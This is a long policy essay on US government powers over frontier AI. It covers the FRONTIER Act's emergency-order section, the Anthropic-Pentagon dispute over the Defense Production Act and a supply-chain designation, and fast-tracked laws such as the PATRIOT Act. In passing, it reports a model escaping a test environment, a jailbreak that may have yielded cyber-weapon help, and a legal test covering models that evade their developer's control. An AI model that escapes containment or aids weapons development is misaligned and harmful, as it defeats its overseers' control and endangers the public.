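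On 23 July six House members from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would regulate developers of frontier models. Representative Erin Houchin, one of the six, cited an escape from a test environment that week as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Most of the bill concerns disclosure and audits, but Section 8 would create emergency powers to act as a brake on dangerous AI.

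Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, its deployment or its use inside the company on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also play one of three parts in that incident:

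- It gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk broadly, as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which requires the risk, but not the harm, to be present or near. A model that might help someone build a weapon two years from now could arguably qualify as an imminent risk today.

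It is unclear whether the June jailbreak would have met this test. It might have if Sacks was right about a working cyber weapon, but if Anthropic was right, there were only a few minor flaws, which would cause nowhere near $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's point that rival models could find the same flaws would have only partly helped its case. The bill does not count publicly available help toward a weapon, but its separate exclusion for public information applies only if the information is available from a source other than an AI model of this general kind.

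The July escape would have fitted the bill's reporting rules better than its emergency power. Developers would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not anyone was hurt, but an emergency order would require a risk of mass injury or enormous damage. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, sought in August to add language on containing models.

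The power would not reach some dangerous models. It covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. Anthropic's framework starts at a tenth of that amount and allows for the possibility that dangerous models will take less computing to train over time. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. An order works best on a model like Fable 5, which customers reach through the developer's servers. It would extend to modified copies and to people who knowingly help the developer get around it, but it would not delete copies from other people's computers if the developer had already published the model's weights.

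### How an emergency order would run

The secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary determined in writing that the danger was too imminent to wait. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and the secretary could not issue another against the same activity unless the facts were materially different.

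To go further, the secretary would need a final order, backed by a written finding that states its factual basis. The order would lapse after 90 days. The secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal would require a new finding based on the current facts. There would be no limit on the number of renewals and no vote in Congress. This is a mild restraint compared with Ackerman's escalator, which makes each extension harder to get, but it requires more of an official than the notice that extends a national emergency for another year.

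The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the government would bear the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supported the order, and it would have to hand over the information it had relied on. But the secretary would pick the hearing officer and make the decision. Once the order was final, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The burden there would in effect shift to the developer, because the court could set the order aside only if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

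Each violation of an order would cost up to $10 million, with each day counting as a separate violation. Willful violations would be crimes, punishable by fines of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison.

The bill would also take powers away from the executive. Federal officials, including the president, could use only section 8 to restrict a developer's frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. No other law could authorize such a restriction unless it expressly referred to section 8, and a company that received an unauthorized restriction could sue to have it declared unenforceable. The executive could therefore not send another June letter, or use IEEPA or the Defense Production Act, on that ground. But the clause applies only if imminent catastrophic risk is the government's reason. An official could cite espionage or foreign access instead, or give as little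 detail as Commerce gave Anthropic, and the company would then have to prove what the real reason was.

The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning disclosure, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic AI risks. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53 among the laws this part targets. So the same bill that created a federal brake would displace one of the few existing statutory checks on AI.

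### The letter and the bill compared

| | Letter of 12 June | FRONTIER Act order |
|---|---|---|
| Published standard | None for recalling a model | Definition of imminent catastrophic risk in the statute |
| Time limit | None made public; the order lasted 18 days | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable on a new finding |
| Appeal | Export law exempts such decisions from most ordinary judicial review | Hearing at the Commerce Department, then a federal court once the order is final |
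| Public record | Commerce did not publish the letter; Anthropic disclosed it | Final orders, renewals and rescissions published with redactions; every order sent to Congress within three days |

The bill does better on every row, but it would have changed less in June than the table implies. If Commerce had served its order on 12 June as a provisional order under section 8, Anthropic would have had until 22 June to ask for a hearing. If it had asked on the last day, the secretary would have had until 22 July to decide. The provisional order could have stood until 27 July, and a final order issued that day would have run until 25 October, before any renewal.

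The government backed down on 30 June. Under the bill, no court could have reviewed the order by then unless Commerce had already made it final or Anthropic had argued that the law itself was unconstitutional. Anthropic would have gained an explanation, because Commerce would have had to describe the danger, state the conditions for lifting the order and send its preliminary reasons to Congress by 15 June. If Commerce later rescinded the order, it would have had to publish that decision and the reasons for it. But if a provisional order lapsed, the public might never see the order.

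The bill may also give companies that want to reach a judge quickly a reason to skip the hearing, since asking for one delays the final order and therefore court review. The secretary could respond by leaving the provisional order in place until it expired. Under Anthropic's suggestion, a judge would always be involved, because an emergency order would be reversed unless a court upheld it in time.

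### A power to stop a model can be used against a rival

Many people who accept that someone should be able to stop a dangerous model still worry about who would hold that power. An official who can take a company's best product off the market can use safety as a pretext to punish a company he dislikes or help its competitors.

The June export order gave them reason to worry. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon, which had labeled it a supply chain risk. Hegseth celebrated the order and said it proved the Pentagon had been right to have "kicked [Anthropic] out of our building—forever". The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. Even Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute who blamed Anthropic for inviting controls on AI, called the order "a significant escalation in the politicization of AI".

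Other facts suggest the administration was not pursuing a vendetta. The warning reportedly came from Amazon, which had a reason to keep quiet because it has invested in Anthropic. An administration intent on punishing the company would also probably not have relented within 18 days. The evidence does not settle the motive, partly because the letter was secret. Anthropic could not show that Commerce had treated it differently from a rival in the same position, and Commerce could not rebut that charge without publishing its reasons.

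Defenders of emergency powers reply that a statute can limit their abuse. Rozenshtein drew that lesson from the events of June, arguing that Congress should set "meaningful standards and a defined process" if Washington means to switch frontier models on and off. The reply is persuasive about orders that are secret, indefinite or baseless. A purely vindictive order would be harder to sustain if the secretary had to write down a factual basis, show it to the company and defend it at a hearing.

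The argument is less persuasive about an order that has some basis but singles out one company. Section 8, unlike Anthropic's framework, does not require the secretary to treat equally dangerous models alike. A court might ask why the secretary had spared a similar model, since unexplained differences in treatment can make a decision arbitrary, but it could not do so until the order was final. The technical safeguard is also weaker than it looks. The secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making a finding only if the department has already published methods for one, and section 8 does not require it to publish any. The secretary must consult the under secretary for AI security, but appoints that official and can overrule them. If the title of *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* is right, the under secretary might have little to offer anyway.

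Statutory limits of this kind also don't prevent favoritism through inaction. The secretary "may" issue an order but is never required to. Independent auditors would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours, but only at developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Even then, the secretary would only have to consider the report. A secretary who wanted to protect a favored company could leave its dangerous model running, and nobody could use the bill to force an order. For people who support emergency powers as a brake because they fear a catastrophe, that may be the more serious abuse.

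### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act has not become law. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the bill since it was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Subramanyam had pushed for a committee to take it up that month, but Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that by 16 September the window for Congress to act on AI before the midterm elections was "essentially shut". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation.

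If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it lapses, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Members of the next Congress have shown more interest in regulating AI, but Londono (2026) noted in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill would still have to survive a presidential veto. A president has an obvious reason to veto this one, since section 8 would take away his freedom to use other emergency powers for the same purpose. Meanwhile, Commerce can still send another letter like the one it sent in June.

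## Can the government override an AI company's safety limits?

Anthropic's contracts let the military use its model Claude for most purposes, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop those two limits, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without them.

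An AI company's safety limits are a check on AI, although no statute requires them. If the government can order the company to drop them, it can remove that check without changing any law.

### What is left of the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War with seven titles and let four of them lapse in 1953. Title II had allowed the government to requisition property, Title IV to control prices and wages, Title V to settle labor disputes, and Title VI to restrict consumer and real estate credit. The loss of Title II probably matters most for AI. Without it, the act doesn't expressly allow the government to take something a company owns, such as a model's weights, although the government can still order the company to do business with it.

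Three titles of the Defense Production Act remain in force. Title I, on priorities and allocations, lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and put those contracts ahead of other work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title III offers loans, purchases and subsidies to companies that expand production. Title VII contains the act's definitions, a power to gather information from industry, and authority for voluntary agreements between companies and the government. Only Title I could plausibly let the government override a safety limit, since a company can turn down Title III money and Title VII mostly requires it to provide information.

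Presidents of both parties have used the Defense Production Act for purposes well beyond mobilizing for war. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that they could do so because the definition of national defense keeps expanding. President Biden applied the act to AI in 2023, when an executive order used Title VII to make developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. Republicans called this overreach, and Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Biden's order had left developers free to train and sell what they liked, whereas Title I, which Hegseth was probably threatening to use, would have been far more intrusive. Biden's precedent would still have made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the act does not cover AI at all.

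### Three orders the president could give

Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the reach of the act's Title I depends on what the government asks for. Title I's main provision lets the president require that defense orders "take priority over performance under any other contract or order". It also lets him make a company accept a contract it is able to perform, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks national defense requires.

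The simplest order would be for priority access to a model the company already sells. The government would place a rated order with Anthropic, which a company must fill before its other work, and Claude would process the Pentagon's requests ahead of everyone else's. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software, and its legality is well established. Delays for Anthropic's other customers would be a weak objection, because a priority order is meant to put the government's work first. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a rated order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", but Anthropic would already be supplying the model. A free-speech objection would also be weak, because Anthropic would be providing the same service to a customer it had already accepted.

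Priority access might not remove a company's safety limits. A company may reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", and Anthropic could argue that its limits on use are among those terms.

Hegseth more likely wanted to order the same model without the contractual limits. The government would argue that the product is unchanged because the weights and capabilities are the same and only the terms of sale differ. Anthropic could neither enforce its limits technically nor see how the military used Claude, which supports the government's argument, since dropping the limits would change the company's legal rights but not the software. The government could also cite the allocation power, which the president may use "upon such conditions" as he deems necessary. Anthropic would answer that the limits are part of the service and that it offers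 Claude to nobody without them. If a court agreed, the rule on items not supplied would protect the company.

There is little precedent. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, found that presidents had barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, when the government rationed metals such as aluminum and copper. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the act applies to AI, thought neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language arguably favors the government. Anthropic could object on free speech grounds to being made to assist in uses it publicly condemns. But the order would compel a service rather than a statement, so this objection would probably be harder to win than one about retraining.

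The most extreme order would require Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards. The Pentagon might want this if Claude kept declining its requests, because a new contract would not change what the model has learned to refuse. The act's definition of "services" gives the government some support, since it includes the development of a critical technology item. But a retrained model looks much more like a new product than an old model on new terms does, so the rule on items a company does not supply fits this case best. Some agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, hold that they can make companies accept contracts for things they don't ordinarily make. Baker thinks Congress would have had to state such a power clearly, and did not.

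The nearest analogy is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request, concluding that Congress had chosen not to grant that authority. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that fills gaps in other statutes. The government would start from a stronger position under the Defense Production Act (DPA) because it expressly grants a power to compel.

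Forced retraining also raises the most serious free-speech question. If a developer's training decisions are editorial choices, an order to remove safeguards would force it to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic curation of content is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far the principle extends.

The two Commerce rules protect a company less than they seem to, because each applies unless Commerce directs otherwise. A company facing a determined administration would have to win on statutory or constitutional grounds.

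### What the tariff ruling implies

Hegseth made his threat four days after the Supreme Court rejected another broad reading of an emergency law. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, the justices ruled 6 to 3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. IEEPA lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property in a declared emergency. The administration argued that regulating imports includes taxing them, but the statute does not mention tariffs or duties, and no earlier president had used it to impose them.

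Three of the six justices also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authorization from Congress before it claims a power of vast economic or political importance. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

Rozenshtein thinks the major questions doctrine would make courts skeptical of the more ambitious DPA orders. Baker makes a similar argument about unfamiliar products, that Congress would have said so if it meant to grant so large a power. But unlike in the tariff case, the president's lawyers would not have to find the power in a general word like "regulate", because the DPA expressly lets him compel contracts. An order to one company also might not count as a major question, as tariffs on much of the world's trade did. The tariff ruling is therefore most useful against forced retraining and has little bearing on a priority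 order.

### A bill to narrow Title I, and an unclear expiry date

Congress could settle some of this itself. The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), which the House Financial Services Committee approved 41 to 0 in April, would let the president invoke Title I only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. At present he can invoke it whenever he deems doing so "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense".

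The new condition would restrain the president only modestly, since he declares national emergencies himself and dozens are usually in force. He would at least have to connect his order to one of them, and a company could contest that connection in court. The condition would also give him a reason to declare another emergency. The changes to Title I that the Congressional Research Service describes would not settle whether the government can override a supplier's terms or demand a product the supplier doesn't make. As of mid-August, the bill had no Senate companion.

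The bill would extend the DPA to September 2031. Most of the act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, but it appears to have been extended. On 8 October Trump announced plans to provide refineries with up to $150 million in Title III funding, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026), which he presumably would not have done if the law had lapsed. One sunset clause covers most of the act, so an extension of Title III would normally have included Title I. This evidence is indirect and doesn't establish a new end date. The extension may well be short, since lawmakers used a stopgap funding bill to extend a law on sharing cyber-threat information only to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

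### From an ultimatum to a blacklist

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Amodei told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred. The same limits had been in place when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

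Hegseth's January memorandum made the demand department policy. On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He might instead use the DPA to make it provide Claude without the limits.

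It is hard to see how Claude could be both too risky to buy and too important to go without. But as Rozenshtein pointed out the next day, Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat of an order changed Anthropic's behavior. Other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, allowing six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. He warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He said Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months.

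No DPA order appears to have followed. Lawfare reported that by that Friday the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favor of the designation and the ban. On 3 March Hegseth formalized the designation under two procurement laws. In a four-page supporting memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned of "a black box controlled by a hostile party". The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the unfinished contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

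### Two statutes, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two designations rested on different laws. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets an excluded company go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, as Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Anthropic challenged the other designation in a California district court, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

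The early rulings differed. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the measures before her while the case continued. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. It weighed the financial harm to one company against having courts manage how the Pentagon "secures vital AI technology during an active military conflict" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court treated the war as a reason for judges to hold back, which is close to the deference that Posner and Vermeule recommend. The final rulings differed in the same way.

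| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Result | Designation, federal ban and contractor boycott unlawful | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |
| Why officials acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused contract terms |
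| Security risk | No articulable basis for expecting sabotage | "Ample support" for a risk the law covers |
| Acting without prior notice | Unconstitutional, as officials had shown no urgency | Lawful on urgent national security grounds |

The wording of the two laws explains part of the split. The law at issue in California concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. The 2018 act refers more broadly to what "any person" might do. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the Pentagon's decision under that act in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether the company met the act's definition of a supply chain risk. The majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, and Frazier (2026) objected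 in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

The courts drew opposite conclusions from the same events. Lin concluded that the designation was retaliation for protected speech. She noted that officials had raised no concern about Anthropic's trustworthiness until the argument became public. Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the designation, and Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance". The D.C. Circuit instead attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, according to Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

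There is evidence for both readings. Hegseth's ultimatum was about the contract, and he delivered it two days before Amodei's public refusal, so the refusal clearly mattered. But the refusal doesn't explain the rest of his actions well, because a department worried about its own systems had no need to stop its contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work.

The government's evidence of danger weakened during the California case. Michael had written that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the military has deployed it, and that the department tests each new version before use. The government stopped defending Michael's claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, which left only its lack of trust in the company.

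In the D.C. Circuit, opacity and distrust were nearly enough by themselves to justify the supply-risk label. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May hearing, Judge Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Rao called it a "fundamental black box". The same is true of every frontier model, so if opacity and distrust suffice, the Pentagon could exclude any supplier after a disagreement. CCIA, an industry group, expresses roughly this fear in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

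The most defensible version of the government's case rests on the uncertainty a commander faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses, and it doesn't depend on sabotage. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that Lin gave this uncertainty too little weight, though he accepted her point that invoking national security cannot end judicial review. His argument is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin said the Pentagon was free to do, but a much weaker reason for the boycott.

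The judges also disagreed about whether the Pentagon faced an actual emergency. An agency normally has to warn a company and hear its reply before excluding it, and the Pentagon did neither. The D.C. Circuit accepted that urgent national security grounds justified skipping these steps. Lin found that officials had not shown any urgency. The record supports her finding, since the Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude and was still negotiating to buy more of it. Hearing Anthropic's reply might also have corrected Michael's mistake about what the company could do to a deployed model.

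On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). He noted that the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

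### What no court has decided

The courts blocked the broadest measures within a month but have not blocked the narrower one. Lin's rulings protect Anthropic's business with civilian agencies, and with contractors on work unrelated to the Pentagon's systems. The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of those systems, even when a contractor would supply it. For now, a company that insists on safety limits can lose its military business without losing everything else. That still gives the government considerable leverage, especially when competitors will sign contracts without the limits. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would have cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

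Neither ruling decides whether the government could have forced Anthropic to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. Lin mentioned the DPA threat only as evidence that officials did not really regard the company as a saboteur. Her reasoning would help a developer who received a DPA order as punishment for speaking out, but it would do little for one who received a neutrally worded order with a plausible military purpose. The allocation power is still almost as untested as before the dispute, and courts have not settled whether training a model is speech.

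Because the act makes disobedience a crime, a company that received such an order would probably obey under protest and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which can sometimes be granted within days. If the judge declined because of a war, as the D.C. Circuit did in April, the company would have to hand over the model while the case went on. It might win months later, but Anthropic has given evidence that it cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. The company would then depend on the Pentagon to stop using its copy.

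## What laws passed at crisis speed leave out

Much of the fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about the meaning of a few words, such as "services" in the Defense Production Act and "adversary" in a procurement law. A legislature can best settle such questions while it is still working on the bill. Ordinarily a committee holds hearings, where officials, experts and opponents testify, and then reviews and amends the text. Staff estimate what the bill will cost and how it will affect people's rights. Members get days or weeks to read it before they vote, and where there are two chambers, much of this happens twice.

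Fast procedures keep the votes but shorten or skip most other steps in passing a law. Those steps help catch different kinds of mistakes. At a hearing, a police chief may warn that officers will misread a new power. A legislator who has a weekend to read the bill may notice that a clause applies more broadly than its sponsor intended.

### The PATRIOT Act

The USA PATRIOT Act, which was more than 300 pages long and widened the US government's surveillance and investigative powers, became law 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

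| Date in 2001 | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 September | The Justice Department gives Congress its draft |
| 2–3 October | House members introduce a bill, and the Judiciary Committee approves it 36 to 0 |
| 11 October | The Senate rejects three amendments and passes its own bill 96 to 1 |
| 12 October | House leaders replace the committee's text with one close to the Senate's, and the House passes it 337 to 79 the same day |
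| 23 October | House members introduce a compromise bill |
| 24 October | The House passes it 357 to 66 |
| 25 October | The Senate passes it 98 to 1 |
| 26 October | President Bush signs it |

According to *The Making of the USA PATRIOT Act I*, the legal literature commonly describes the USA PATRIOT Act as rushed through without the usual procedure. That description fits the final bill, which took three days from introduction to signature, better than it fits the whole six-week process. Congress held hearings in September, and a House committee amended a bill. But House leaders then discarded the committee's version and brought up the compromise under a procedure that allowed no amendments.

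The act is so hard to read that more time might have helped less than expected. Boston Review called it "almost unreadable" because most of it consists of insertions and deletions in older statutes. To find out what a section did, a member had to look up the older statute and work out how it would read once amended. Staff normally do that work during the committee stage.

In *The USA PATRIOT Act*, the Justice Department later defended the law by arguing that many of its tools were decades old and that investigators already used them against drug traffickers and organized crime. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that Congress invented the powers in a panic, but the same tools can work differently in intelligence investigations. Unlike many drug investigations, these usually don't end in a trial, where the defense can challenge how investigators got their evidence.

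Two provisions of the Patriot Act caused trouble. Section 505 made it easier for the FBI to demand phone and financial records without a judge's approval. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2007 that these requests rose from about 8,500 in 2000 to about 47,000 in 2005, and that agents had repeatedly broken the rules for making them. Section 215 let the FBI obtain "any tangible things" for a terrorism investigation with the approval of a secret court. From 2006 the government used it to collect millions of Americans' phone records in bulk. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorized this, and James Sensenbrenner, who had introduced the act in the House, made a similar argument.

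The government's argument for the phone program relied on the word "relevant", which Congress added to section 215 when it renewed the law in 2006. By then Congress had been debating the act for more than four years, so the program is hard to blame on the haste of 2001.

### The Coronavirus Act

The UK's Coronavirus Act 2020 gave public bodies emergency powers to deal with COVID-19. Parliament passed it in four sitting days, according to the Institute for Government's *Coronavirus Act 2020*.

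| Date in 2020 | Step |
|---|---|
| 3 March | The government outlines its policy in an action plan |
| 17 March | It publishes a more detailed prospectus |
| 19 March | Ministers introduce the bill, at 321 pages |
| 23 March | The House of Commons completes every stage without a recorded vote |
| 24 March | The House of Lords debates the bill's principles |
| 25 March | The Lords complete the remaining stages, and the bill becomes law |

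Parliament kept more of its ordinary scrutiny than these dates imply. Ministers published 73 pages of explanatory notes and a 31-page memorandum on human rights with the bill, as Sceptical Scot's *Coronavirus Bill and beyond* (2020) noted, and two Lords committees managed to report on it, according to New Law Journal. But the bill grew from 87 clauses when ministers introduced it to 102 when it became law. The Lords passed it without amendment, according to rightsnet's *Coronavirus Bill completes its passage through both Houses of Parliament* (2020), so the additions must have come during the single day in the Commons, after members had spent the weekend reading the shorter version.

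Konstadinides and Marsons (2020), in *Covid-19 and its impact on the constitutional relationship between Government and Parliament*, thought the pandemic clearly justified fast-tracking legislation. They pointed out that a law passed quickly need not be a bad one, but worried about how little time members of Parliament had.

In spring 2020 the Crown Prosecution Service reviewed the first 231 charges under the new coronavirus laws. All 44 charges under the Coronavirus Act were wrong, because the police had used powers over potentially infectious people without any evidence that the people they charged were infectious. Only 12 of the 187 charges (about 6 percent) under the separate lockdown regulations were wrong, even though ministers had put those regulations into force before Parliament voted on them. The act had received more scrutiny but had the worse record. The most likely reason is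 that the lockdown rules applied to everyone, while the act's power covered a narrow group that an officer could not easily identify. A hearing with police witnesses might have exposed that problem, but so might better guidance after the act passed.

### Making ministers explain the hurry

Britain already had a safeguard against needless haste, which came from a 2009 inquiry by the House of Lords Constitution Committee. The committee examined several anti-terrorism laws and the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, a hurried response to attacks on people. It held that governments should use the fast track only in exceptional circumstances, according to UK Parliament's *Constitution Committee sets out fast-track legislation proposals* (2009).

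The committee's main proposal was that ministers should justify a bill's speed in its explanatory notes and in a statement to the House. They should explain why each part of the bill was urgent, whether existing law would be enough, how far outsiders had been able to comment, and, if the bill had no sunset clause, why not. The government had adopted the recommendation by January 2010, according to UK Parliament's *Lords Committee welcomes adoption of recommendations* (2010).

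The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation* lists bills fast-tracked since 1974, nearly all of which went through the Commons in one day. Some had nothing to do with an emergency. A 1983 bill, for example, addressed lawyers' concern that common business practices broke an older companies act. The Commons gave the 321-page Coronavirus Act about as much time as it had given to bills that corrected drafting errors.

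A duty to explain is a mild restraint, because a minister with a poor explanation can still go ahead. In 2019 the Lords committee was still complaining that governments routinely fast-tracked Northern Ireland legislation, which it called "constitutionally unacceptable" (Scottish Legal News' *Lords committee regrets 'constitutionally unacceptable' fast-tracking of Northern Ireland legislation*). The US House of Representatives has a rule that sounds stricter, giving members 72 hours to read a bill, but a majority can waive it.

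### AI provisions in must-pass bills

Congress can also pass an AI provision with little scrutiny when there is no emergency, by attaching it to a must-pass bill. These bills fund the government or authorize the armed forces, and few members want to be responsible for defeating one. Opponents of the attached provision, called a rider, often can't vote against it without voting against everything else in the bill.

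In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for a large budget bill that included a ten-year bar on enforcing state AI laws. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known the provision was there and would have voted no if she had. A no from her would have defeated the bill. The Senate voted on the AI provision separately and removed it on 1 July by 99 to 1. The margin exaggerates how unpopular the idea was, since a compromise among Republicans had just collapsed and even some supporters of the bar voted to take it out. Still, the provision had come close to becoming law even though almost no senator would defend it in a separate vote.

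Republican leaders tried again that November to preempt state enforcement of AI laws, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They hoped to add the provision to the annual defense bill, but the bill passed without it, and Trump issued his December executive order on state AI laws instead. By June 2026, states were "increasingly" regulating AI despite his warnings, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

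The next attempt was more open. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft with a three-year bar on state laws, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). An AI safety group promptly objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it seven weeks after the draft, so critics had a text to dispute beforehand.

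Sponsors of other AI measures still prefer the defense bill. Senators from both parties had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in an early version of the 2027 bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). Antitrust suits are a check on AI developers, but the threat of one may also stop rivals from agreeing to slow down or to share safety information. Whether an exemption makes AI safer would depend on its wording, which a hearing could examine. The tactic also appeals to people who want more checks. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* asked Congress to include limits on military AI in the same bill.

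The 2027 defense bill has had unusual difficulty getting through Congress. The House passed it on 22 July by 216 to 212, a vote that was close mostly because Democrats objected to the war in Iran. Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version a week earlier. Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that House leaders had also arranged to attach a contested voting bill to it. In mid-October, WilmerHale's *Lame Duck, High Stakes* (2026) still listed the defense bill as year-end business, along with government funding, which runs out on 11 December. Any AI provision in either bill will have to compete for attention with a war, a possible shutdown and the last weeks of Republican control.

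Democrats take over both chambers on 3 January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in its later briefing *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas on chip exports, the use of AI in war planning, and how companies test models before release. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, predicts that within a few months Congress will pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. That may be optimistic, because Democrats, with 55 Senate seats, would need five Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most contested bills require, and Trump could still veto the result.

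### When a shock is the only chance

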